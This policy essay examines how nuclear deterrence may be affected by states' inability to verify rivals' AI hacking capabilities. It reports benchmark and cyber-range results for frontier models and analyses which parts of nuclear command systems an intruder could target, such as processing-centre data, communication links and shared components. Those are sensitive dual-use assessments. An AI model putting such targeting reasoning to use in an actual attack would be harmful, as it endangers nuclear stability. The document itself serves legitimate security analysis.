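# Nuclear deterrence when states cannot verify each other's AI cyber capabilities

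## What makes a nuclear deterrent stable, and where does hacking come in?

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons, and each relies on its rivals believing that retaliation would outweigh anything they gained by attacking. For most of the nuclear age, strategists worried mainly that one side might destroy the other's missiles and bombers in a nuclear strike. Hacking is now a worry too, because nuclear forces depend on digital networks to detect attacks and pass on orders, and an intruder in those networks might delay retaliation without destroying any missiles. Artificial intelligence is making intrusion faster and cheaper, and no government can measure how far a rival has advanced in using it this way.

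### Retaliation and the second strike

Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology and national security at the White House, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, that a state is deterred when it expects pursuing its aims to bring too much loss or too uncertain a result, or when it expects the punishment to outweigh the benefit. Her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave the United States and Russia as an example. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. But the United States can push Russia only so far, because on issues Russia cares about enough, it can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

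A threat to retaliate requires weapons that would still work after the other side had fired first. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the research institute RAND, criticized the tendency in 1950s American debate to measure deterrence by counting bombers and rockets. He pointed out that one obsolete bomber with one old bomb might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so even a large arsenal might fail to deter. He wrote that a state needs "a capability to strike second". Strategists still use the term "second-strike capability" for the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack.

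States protect their nuclear weapons from a first strike in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons over hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Britain keeps its warheads on submarines, while Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move by road. Submarines are the hardest to find, because the ocean is vast and seawater blocks radar. Winter-Levy noted that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. An attacker would have to find all of them at the same moment. A single survivor, which by his figure could carry as many as 200 warheads, would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

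Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear forces or their command, by any means, to limit retaliation. States that plan for them usually also want air and missile defences to intercept any surviving weapons the enemy launches. According to *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020), the United States openly acknowledges that it would try to limit the damage it suffered in a nuclear war, analysts believe Russian doctrine contains a similar idea, and India may be moving the same way. Lalwani listed the attacker's options as destroying the whole arsenal, building defences good enough to stop the retaliation, or disabling the networks leaders use to order it. Hacking is most directly relevant to the third option, though spying could also help with the first by locating mobile launchers.

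Attacking a rival's nuclear forces once seemed to require nuclear weapons, which was itself a reason for caution. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* raises the concern that this may be changing. An attacker using only non-nuclear means might expect its victim to hesitate to retaliate with nuclear weapons, even after serious damage to the victim's nuclear forces.

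Specialists disagree about how secure second-strike capabilities are. Much of the literature assumes that a secure capability is easy to obtain, but Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, observes that weak command and control undermines this assumption. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a brief based on a 2017 journal article, argues that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing are exposing arsenals that used to be safe. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes a more optimistic school, which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is already too much. If the optimists are right, hacking would tempt a state to strike first only if it were almost certain to prevent retaliation.

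### Surviving, and believing that one would survive

Crisis stability is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports this definition as the narrowest of several that the American arms negotiator Edward Warner found in use. Acton's own definition is narrower still, calling a crisis stable when neither government "has or perceives an incentive" to fire nuclear weapons first out of fear that its rival is about to.

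The underlying idea comes from Thomas Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Suppose that whoever fires first could destroy many of the other side's weapons. A government that fears a strike then considers striking before it loses the chance. The other government can work this out, so it becomes more afraid and has more reason to strike first, even if neither wanted war. The reverse case appears in a passage of early strategic writing in a paper from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. A side that is confident its own weakness does not tempt the enemy can hold back, and the enemy, knowing this, can relax as well.

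Critics have long found this too mechanical. Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse in 1988, objected that states do not usually attack each other out of a mistaken belief that the other is about to attack. Acton agrees, but replies that nobody claimed they did. In his view, the theory applies once relations have broken down for some other reason and nuclear use has become a realistic prospect. That seems right, and the same limit applies to hacking. Doubts about a computer network are unlikely to start a conflict, but they could make an existing one more dangerous. Acton also thinks a frightened state would be more likely to use a few weapons, to scare its opponent into backing down, than to attempt an all-out disarming strike, which only Russia could come close to carrying out against the United States.

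Acton's word "perceives" matters because a government's belief about whether a nuclear force would survive an attack can drive a crisis even if the belief is wrong. Writers on deterrence often merge this belief with the force's actual ability to survive, which depends on silos, submarines and radios. In October 1969, at the height of a border conflict with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack, which never came.

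Beliefs can differ even about a single system. Acton's 2020 article cites three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who think their country's nuclear command is very likely safe from hackers because it is isolated and well protected. It also cites another influential Russian scholar who calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats, able to paralyse the whole command system.

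A state can be wrong about whether its nuclear deterrent works. If it doubts a sound deterrent, it may disperse its missiles, issue threats or, at the extreme, fire early. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, find it more insidious when a state trusts a deterrent that has been crippled. The state goes on making nuclear threats it thinks it can carry out, while its rival, having secretly hacked the system, thinks they are empty. Each then expects the other to back down. The paper describes a nuclear relationship as stable when both sides understand how terrible retaliation would be and each believes that the other understands it too.

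Cold War governments could supply that understanding fairly easily. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and left their missile and submarine bases visible to satellites, because showing an enemy a nuclear missile does little to help him stop it. A state can't show off an intrusion the same way, because proving it has one gives the target what it needs to close the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

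### What an intruder could do to a nuclear force

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, command posts and links through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, describes its task as an "always-never" requirement, meaning that the weapons must always be ready when a legitimate order comes and must never go off without one. These demands conflict because a missile ready to launch at a moment's notice is easier to launch by mistake, while one with many safeguards is easier for an enemy to disable before launch.

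A *vulnerability* is a flaw in one's own systems that an intruder could use. An *exploit* is a working means of using a flaw in someone else's. One state's exploit therefore corresponds to another's vulnerability, but a vulnerability may exist for years before anyone finds a way to use it. An *offensive cyber operation* is an intrusion meant to disrupt, corrupt or disable a system, rather than only spy on it. In the wargame in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), teams with an exploit learned that they could very probably cut off the rival's ability to launch for an unknown length of time, and teams with a vulnerability learned that the rival could do the same to them. The designers deliberately chose a worst case, and thought such a tool unlikely to exist unless the target had a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups.

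The first links in the chain are the warning sensors, the satellites and radars that look for missile launches. A cyber operation might blind them, so that a real attack goes unseen, or mislead them, so that operators see an attack that is not happening. A false warning of this kind has happened by accident, when someone at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, loaded a nuclear war training tape into a live system. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that it is at least technically possible to cause such an error on purpose, though they note that NORAD caught its errors. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, thinks that attacks on single sensors matter less than they used to, since modern warning draws on so many. However, the data now flow into a few large processing centres, and she worries that small falsifications there could lead operators to distrust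 everything they see.

Leaders decide whether to launch and issue the order from command posts. States deliberately keep few of them so that no rogue officer can start a war, which makes losing one more serious. An intruder might block a genuine order or distort the information leaders act on. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, did something similar on a small scale by feeding the plant's operators reassuring readings while their machines failed. Schneider ranks command posts as the most dangerous part of the system to lose but the least likely to be hacked, because outsiders have so little access to them.

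Orders and reports travel by radio, satellite and cable, and interference might delay or block an order. Winter-Levy suggested that AI systems might one day hack the means by which states communicate with their own submarines, which would spare an attacker some of the work of finding them. Acton doubts that a cyberattack could disrupt communications for long, because a state could in time find analogue or even non-electronic ways to pass an order, and nuclear states probably run several separate systems that would not all fail together. He writes that a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button". A pause would still help an attacker with missiles ready, since it would leave more time to destroy launchers and make retaliation less coordinated and easier to intercept. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a pause achieves little unless such a strike follows, because the victim recovers and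 then expects the worst.

Missiles, submarines and bombers also run on software. Lindsay (2020) lists launch failure and guidance failure among the possible results of an intrusion. The main protection is variety, because an intruder would need a different exploit for each type of weapon. Schneider makes an exception for parts that many weapons share, such as a navigation system or chip, though she expects that tampering with a supply chain would take years of planning. Acton notes that, in the extreme case, a state might discover the interference only when it tried to launch.

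### Three pathways to nuclear use

Schneider distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental nuclear use. In deliberate use, a government chooses to use nuclear weapons as part of its strategy. For much of the Cold War, the United States expected Soviet forces to overrun NATO's armies in Europe unless it used nuclear weapons, and its strategy provided for using them.

Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that results from the unintended effects of a conventional war or operation. Acton describes a hypothetical war between the United States and Russia in which American officials wrongly conclude that their early-warning system is under cyberattack. American missile defences use data from that system, so the officials reason that Moscow is weakening the defences before a nuclear strike. American policy explicitly keeps open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear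 command systems. Such misreadings are easier where nuclear and conventional forces share satellites or networks, a condition known as entanglement.

Nuclear use is accidental when nobody with the authority to order it has decided to do so. The *Texas National Security Review* roundtable takes its example from the political scientist Scott Sagan. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear got into the perimeter of a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alerts across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer realised the error before the base launched its nuclear-armed interceptors.

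The first two pathways, deliberate and inadvertent escalation, overlap. Schneider classifies a pre-emptive strike by a state that has lost faith in its second strike as deliberate, because the state means to fire. Acton treats much the same event as inadvertent when the operation that frightened the state was not meant to escalate. When a conventional war or a hacking operation has unintentionally caused the fear, "inadvertent" is the more useful word because it directs attention to what the other side could have done differently.

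### When neither side can tell

Most discussion of AI and nuclear weapons is about whether AI will make a disarming attack possible. Even if it does not, states' ignorance of each other's cyber capabilities could cause a separate problem. Acton explains that early-warning systems have reported missiles that did not exist, but such an error becomes clear when nothing lands. A skilled intrusion may leave no sign at all, so a state that thinks its rival is highly capable could rationally suspect an attack even when its own systems appear normal. It might also blame a hacker for a failure caused by an ageing component.

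Theory does not settle how a government would respond to such a suspicion. Schneider and colleagues set out three possibilities. A government that fears losing its weapons might use them early or loosen its control over them. One that doubts what would work might become more cautious. Or the greater danger might come from a state that is too sure of its own exploits and attempts a counterforce strike. All three depend on what leaders believe about abilities they cannot inspect, including how well the other side could blind, mislead, delay or block their nuclear forces.

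## How capable are AI hacking systems, and could they reach nuclear forces?

Governments judge a rival's hacking ability from both secret intelligence and public information. The amount of public information grew quickly in 2026, as AI companies, a British government institute and independent researchers published tests of how well AI models hack browsers, operating systems and simulated company networks. None of these tests targeted a nuclear command system, so applying the results to nuclear forces requires a chain of further assumptions, some of them weak.

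### Claude Mythos Preview and the pace of progress

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at hacking. The Washington think tank CSIS reported in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that the model had, without human direction, found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to the software's maker) in every major operating system and web browser. It could also chain several flaws into one attack. Anthropic at first gave access only to a few large technology companies, through Project Glasswing. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the policy institute IAPS urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk.

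Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and its release had caused no disaster. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished two easily confused skills, finding a flaw in software and developing an exploit for it.

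On exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Models also scored so close to the maximum on several older benchmarks that those tests could not distinguish a good model from a better one.

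The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already checked it with several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly saved users time because it could often build an exploit to check that a suspected flaw was real.

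That finding matters for nuclear forces because AI could help an intelligence agency turn a flaw it already knew about into a working attack sooner, even if AI found no new flaws.

Progress has also been faster than forecast. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, and according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, newer models have since improved faster than projected. In June, Epoch AI named ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in a browser component, as one of the few benchmarks still hard enough to be informative. OpenAI later reported that its GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent on it.

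These skills also spread beyond the leading companies before long. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by six to ten months. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company. It also succeeded in three of ten attempts on a second range, Cooling Tower, where every other model had failed. AISI then spent five months building a harder range with the security firm SpecterOps. In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had beaten that range too (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

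Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate zones for office work, network management and research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, and software that monitors individual machines for intruders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI planted a weak route for the models to find in each of its earlier ranges, but not in this one.

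Each model began on a machine that was connected to the network but had no login for it. AISI's only instruction was to take control of the research zone. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The testers were surprised that the models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen in its earlier ranges.

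Zorz reports that several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also switched off one group of Windows defences, which worked badly in the simulation, and had not installed the newest security updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones. However, AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

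For nuclear forces, the missing safeguards matter least of these conditions, because a government could leave them out of its own model. The missing defenders matter a great deal. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on a set of separate hacking exercises. It scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51. An intruder in a nuclear command network might have to stay hidden for months until a crisis came, so it would most need the skill that hardly improved.

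Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but whether it does depends largely on what "hardened" means. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical", its top level, if the model can develop working exploits for many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI said Zero Energy supported OpenAI's decision to give both models that rating. A well-defended imitation company is harder to attack than most firms but easier than a missile command post.

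Outside the laboratory, AI hacking has so far been less impressive but more common. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it said none of the weaknesses were new (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Careless organisations can expect more trouble from such attacks. Those who protect nuclear arsenals should be much more careful, although outsiders cannot check whether they are.

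### How a nuclear command system differs from a company network

AISI gave the models a machine already on the network, but with NC3, the nuclear command system, getting that far might be most of the work. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider explains how access varies by link. Tampering with a cable requires physical access, which is hard to get on a rival's own soil and easier at sea. Interfering with a radio relay usually requires being within range and line of sight, and the attacker must then deal with the encryption. Satellite ground stations are easier targets because they stay in one place. She also expects access to become easier as states learn to insert malicious code by radio.

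AI gives attackers little help in getting physical access to a cable, and it is less effective inside an isolated network. The models that beat Zero Energy run on large computers in data centres, and they succeeded by trying things and reacting to the results. Malware cut off from the outside could not query such a model while it ran, so its makers would have to plan most of the attack in advance or find a smaller model that could run on the target's own machines.

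Attackers also face unfamiliar equipment. Browsers and Windows networks are widely used, so a model can learn about them from public documents and an attacker can obtain copies to practise on. But much of a nuclear command system is secret and purpose-built, and an attacker needs a different exploit for each type of weapon. AI probably helps the attacker here. If a state had stolen the software for a rival's communications equipment, a capable model might use it to write a working exploit in days. Zero Energy also weakens the idea that unfamiliarity is itself a strong defence, since the models there worked out methods that nobody had prepared for them. However, they did so by experimenting on the target, and experiments on a live military network might alert the people watching it.

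Redundant channels make it harder to block a launch order. Suppose a state can send the order over four independent channels, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one. The attacker's chance of blocking all four is only about 66 per cent. This assumes that the channels are independent. If two of them contain the same chip or run the same software, one exploit might block both, and an AI model that can read large amounts of code might be good at finding what they share.

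AISI could run its test repeatedly on the same network, but an attacker could not rehearse so freely on a rival's real command system. Even twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 22 per cent. The same model on the same network took about five hours in its fastest run and more than fifteen in its median one. An attacker trying to block a launch order just as its missiles arrive could not rely on such variable timing. It would have to break in long beforehand and hope that its access lasted until the attack.

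A state could practise on a copy of a rival's network, but the copy may be inaccurate. AISI built the Zero Energy network itself, with expert help and an outside review, and its router still did not behave as intended. A government trying to reproduce a rival's secret system from stolen documents would presumably make more mistakes. Defenders should worry about such mistakes too, because the network they built may differ from the secure one they designed.

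AI has therefore made it easier to write exploits, one part of an attack on NC3. It has helped much less with gaining access and staying hidden, and has done little to assure an attacker that the operation would work the first time.

### Hubs, small nodes and shared parts

Schneider argues that how the parts of a nuclear force connect determines which are worth attacking. She thinks earlier writers disagreed about whether hacking would cause nuclear war or encourage restraint because they missed this. She draws on network science, in which a network consists of nodes, such as radars or command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. The internet can lose a large number of nodes at random and keep working because it has so many small nodes and alternative routes, but a network that depends on a few hubs can collapse after losing one or two.

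States still have reasons to build fragile networks with few hubs, which are efficient and give leaders the tight control that nuclear weapons need. Schneider identifies four types of network, based on whether they have few hubs or many small nodes and whether their nuclear parts are separate from conventional forces or entangled with them.

She expects the highest chance of deliberate nuclear use if a network has a few large hubs and is separate from conventional forces. An attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect serious and lasting damage, so it may be tempted to move first. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, inadvertent escalation becomes the main danger. A commander in an ordinary war might attack a hub for conventional reasons and unintentionally cripple the enemy's nuclear warning. If a network has many small nodes and also serves conventional forces, any single node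 is a less attractive target, but the system is so complicated that nuclear accidents are the most likely result. A network with many small nodes that is separate from conventional forces withstands hacking best, but it is also the least efficient and the most expensive.

She derives these hypotheses from theory and applies them to what is publicly known of modern arsenals. She has no real cyberattack on a nuclear command system to test them on. The most useful idea in the scheme may be that deliberate nuclear use becomes more likely when an attacker is confident of the effect, while inadvertent and accidental use come from confusion. A design that removes one of these dangers can therefore increase another.

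Parts of a single arsenal can also differ in type. For most of the nuclear age, missile warning depended on a few satellites that did little else, so the network was fragile but separate from conventional forces. The modern system, with many sensors and few processing centres, can better withstand the loss of a single sensor, but it shares much of its equipment with conventional forces. Weapons, by contrast, have become fewer. The United States and Russia kept fewer bombers, submarines and missiles after the Cold War, so each one matters more, and their cost encourages governments to give them conventional missions too. Command posts remain few by design.

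Schneider then considers three ways an intruder might interfere with a processing centre. The intruder could attack the building's electricity or cooling, but generators and manual backups would probably keep the disruption short, so this would only help a state about to strike. The intruder could attack the communications running in and out, but would again face the problem of gaining access. Or the intruder could leave everything running and alter the data.

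She considers altering the data the most dangerous of the three, because operators who do not fully understand the programs that sort it could lose trust in all of it after a few errors. The intruder would not have to fake a convincing attack. She writes that states that fear this kind of interference might put their forces on alert and give lower commanders advance authority to launch, and a small fault could then cause an accident.

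Losing a command post would do more immediate harm, but corrupting data is much easier, so she ranks data corruption first after accounting for likelihood. Her own article gives two reasons for doubt. A processing centre can compare many sensors and discard false readings from a few of them. Also, judging by the record so far, people seem very cautious about nuclear false alarms, particularly when they suspect hacking. Her answer to the first is reasonable, because an intruder in the centre itself can alter the data after the comparison. The second is harder to answer, and it makes the step from distrust to nuclear use the weakest in her argument.

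Schneider's analysis also suggests that the AI results might apply best to processing centres. These store large databases and run analysis software, so they have more in common with a company's computer network than a submarine's radio does. AISI noted that Zero Energy was unlike most real companies because it used no cloud services and kept everything on its own premises, which might make it a little more like a military network. If AI models become a threat to NC3, the processing centres are a likely place for that threat to start. A state could build spare centres at great expense or defend the few it has, but Schneider points out that it would struggle to prove the defences would hold.

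### Could a large AI lead make a disarming strike possible?

Hacking is only one way AI might threaten a second strike. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a successful disarming attack has always been possible in principle but far too expensive to carry out. The attacker must stop the victim from launching on warning, that is, firing its own missiles before the incoming ones land. It must also destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept whatever missiles survive, and overcome its own reluctance to kill millions of people.

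Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, bases his argument on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out what the other side spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only a tenth as much. Pimpale thinks that AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of submarines, satellite lasers that can detect submarines down to about 200 metres, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might kill tens of thousands of people instead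 of millions, which would make it easier for a leader to consider a strike.

The argument depends on the tenfold figure, which Pimpale's own evidence supports only in part. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made both of these free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require AI to cut most of the cost of building and launching the rockets. Pimpale argues that many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars of parts. That may be right for small electronics, but it is less convincing for fuel, metal and launch pads.

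Pimpale thinks it unlikely that an attacker could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he expects that AI models able to find flaws could be used to confuse it, delay it or reduce confidence in it. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, missiles fired from submarines near the coast arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. Cyberattacks would widen that gap. This fits Acton's idea of a cyberattack as a pause button, because the delay would give missiles already in flight more time to arrive.

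The longer essay gives some reasons for caution. Only the United States and China could attempt such a strike. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success, while the scheme might need around 100,000 in space. The need for physical experiments would also slow research, however clever the AI. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would still need two to five years to build everything, during which a rival could add weapons or raise its alert level. His timetable for software may be too slow, though. He expected models to complete multi-day tasks on their own in the early 2030s, but GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted almost two days in 2026. The comparison is loose because he measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long the model runs.

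In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani are much more sceptical. They think AI is unlikely to give an attacker the near-certainty of success it would need, because a single missed submarine could still retaliate. They consider command systems a more plausible weak point than hidden submarines or deep bunkers. This makes sense because a command network consists partly of software and must accept outside messages to work, while seawater and rock protect a weapon however good the attacker's software is.

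Neither side expects a state to disable a rival's arsenal by hacking, and both think interference with command is more realistic. They disagree mainly about submarines and interceptors, and that disagreement depends on how much AI will speed up research and manufacturing. On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case for the next several years, since Pimpale's satellites and interceptors would take years to build and hacking alone would leave the submarines at sea. The question is much more open for the 2030s.

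Forecasts are hard to settle because experts disagree about the science. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American officials and other experts for an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, and found "deep technical uncertainty". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments taking AI seriously, but they also interviewed people who think that armed forces will be slow to make good use of it.

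In one example, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress. When the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines started its first patrol, detection technology would be fifty years ahead of what the submarine's designers expected it to face at the end of its life. Pruet and colleagues say AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that might make submarine detectors more practical, though there has been no confirmed breakthrough.

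They also list questions AI developers could help answer, such as how far AI will reduce the resources needed for a cyberattack and whether it will shorten how long secrets can last. Ten months later, Zero Energy partly answered the first question, at least for company networks, with a price of $168. The second question matters for NC3 too, because its radio and satellite links rely on encryption. Pruet and colleagues warn that a codebreaking breakthrough could allow false messages and misperception. This danger became more concrete in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

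The way AI improves may matter as much as how much it improves. If progress is gradual, a state that is behind has time to adapt and little reason to attack, but if progress is sudden, that state may fear a decisive disadvantage and consider acting early. Pruet and colleagues describe a third possibility, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. This roughly fits late 2026, when models could take over a defended network for less than the price of a plane ticket, but the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's scenario remained largely unbuilt.

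Pruet and colleagues worry that scientists' uncertainty about whether AI will overturn existing defences is already encouraging governments to do nothing, because expensive preparations look premature. The result may be a period of "false stability". Experts' main disagreement is now whether much more capable AI is two years away or ten. Pruet and colleagues think the difference hardly matters, because security institutions change too slowly to be ready by either date.

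## Why can a state not check what its rival's AI can do in cyberspace?

A state can show a rival its nuclear missiles without making them much less useful, but revealing an exploit can make it worthless. Gartzke and Lindsay based their 2016 account of nuclear hacking on this contrast, before AI models could write exploits. AI has made a rival's abilities even harder to judge because the strongest models are unreleased and their skill changes within months.

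### Showing a missile and showing an exploit

Most weapons lose some value when an enemy studies them, because the enemy can learn to avoid or block them. Nuclear missiles lose much less, since a single one that gets through can destroy a capital. Gartzke and Lindsay concede that nuclear openness was never complete, since states move their launchers around and rivals can't always count them from space. But each superpower could see enough to estimate roughly how terrible a war would be.

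According to one theory of war, openness about weapons helps keep the peace. Two governments that foresee the same outcome of a war can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They are more likely to fight when they expect different outcomes, and secret weapons make such disagreement more likely.

Because of the cyber commitment problem, states keep hacking tools secret even when they would gain from showing them. Suppose state A has an exploit that would cut the link between state B's leaders and their missile crews. A would like B to know this, because B might then give way in a dispute. If A only announces that it has the exploit, B has little reason to believe it, since a state without one could make the same announcement. A must therefore add detail, such as which system the exploit affects and which flaw it uses. But any detail that would convince B would also help B's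 engineers fix the flaw or reroute the link, so A stays silent.

If state A proved it could exploit a flaw in state B's systems, B might offer not to patch it, but A could not trust that offer. This is a commitment problem. Gartzke and Lindsay give an example from 1941. Japan could not warn the United States of what it was able to do at Pearl Harbor, because the Americans could not credibly promise not to disperse their fleet in response. Hacking is an extreme case of this problem because an exploit consists almost entirely of information.

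B learns little from A's silence either. A state with an exploit keeps quiet to protect it, and a state without one may keep quiet or drop vague hints to seem stronger. If A has no exploit and wants to reassure B, it has no evidence to show.

Gartzke and Lindsay use Stuxnet to show how a cyberweapon loses its value once exposed. It took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of discovering it. When they wrote, zero-day vulnerabilities sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market but were worth almost nothing once public. They conclude that hacking is better suited to "winning" than to "warning".

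They allow some exceptions. A reputation for skill can discourage rivals in general, and they think the United States probably gained one from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks, although American officials wanted neither. A threat can also work if the target cannot fix the problem in time, for instance because the attacker's implant is in hardware that is hard to reach.

In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine how states decide whether to reveal military capabilities that depend on secrecy. Revealing a capability can bring political benefits in peacetime but may weaken it in war. They argue that a state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has others that could do the same job and if it expects that the rival cannot or will not counter it. A state is most likely to hide a unique capability that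 the rival could easily counter.

If an AI model can write a new exploit in days, a state loses less by revealing one and might do so to prove its skill. But exploits against nuclear command would probably remain unique. An intruder may have spent years getting into a launch network, and AI does little to restore that access once the target closes it off. So a state might become more willing to show that it is good at hacking in general, while hiding the tools that a nuclear rival most wants to know about.

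### What AI adds to the problem

AI companies now publish a good deal about how well their models hack. This is a little like parading missiles, because it impresses rivals while revealing little that would help them defend themselves. OpenAI could report GPT-6 Astra's score of 100 per cent on a test of browser flaws without helping anyone defend a missile force. Before such tests existed, a foreign government had to infer American skill largely from intrusions that someone had discovered or leaked. It now has published scores, some from a British government institute.

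However, companies do not publish everything about their strongest models. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. A company may also reserve some of a model's abilities for selected users. When OpenAI announced Astra's broad release in September, it said it would at first limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If a government obtained the full version, its rivals might never find out.

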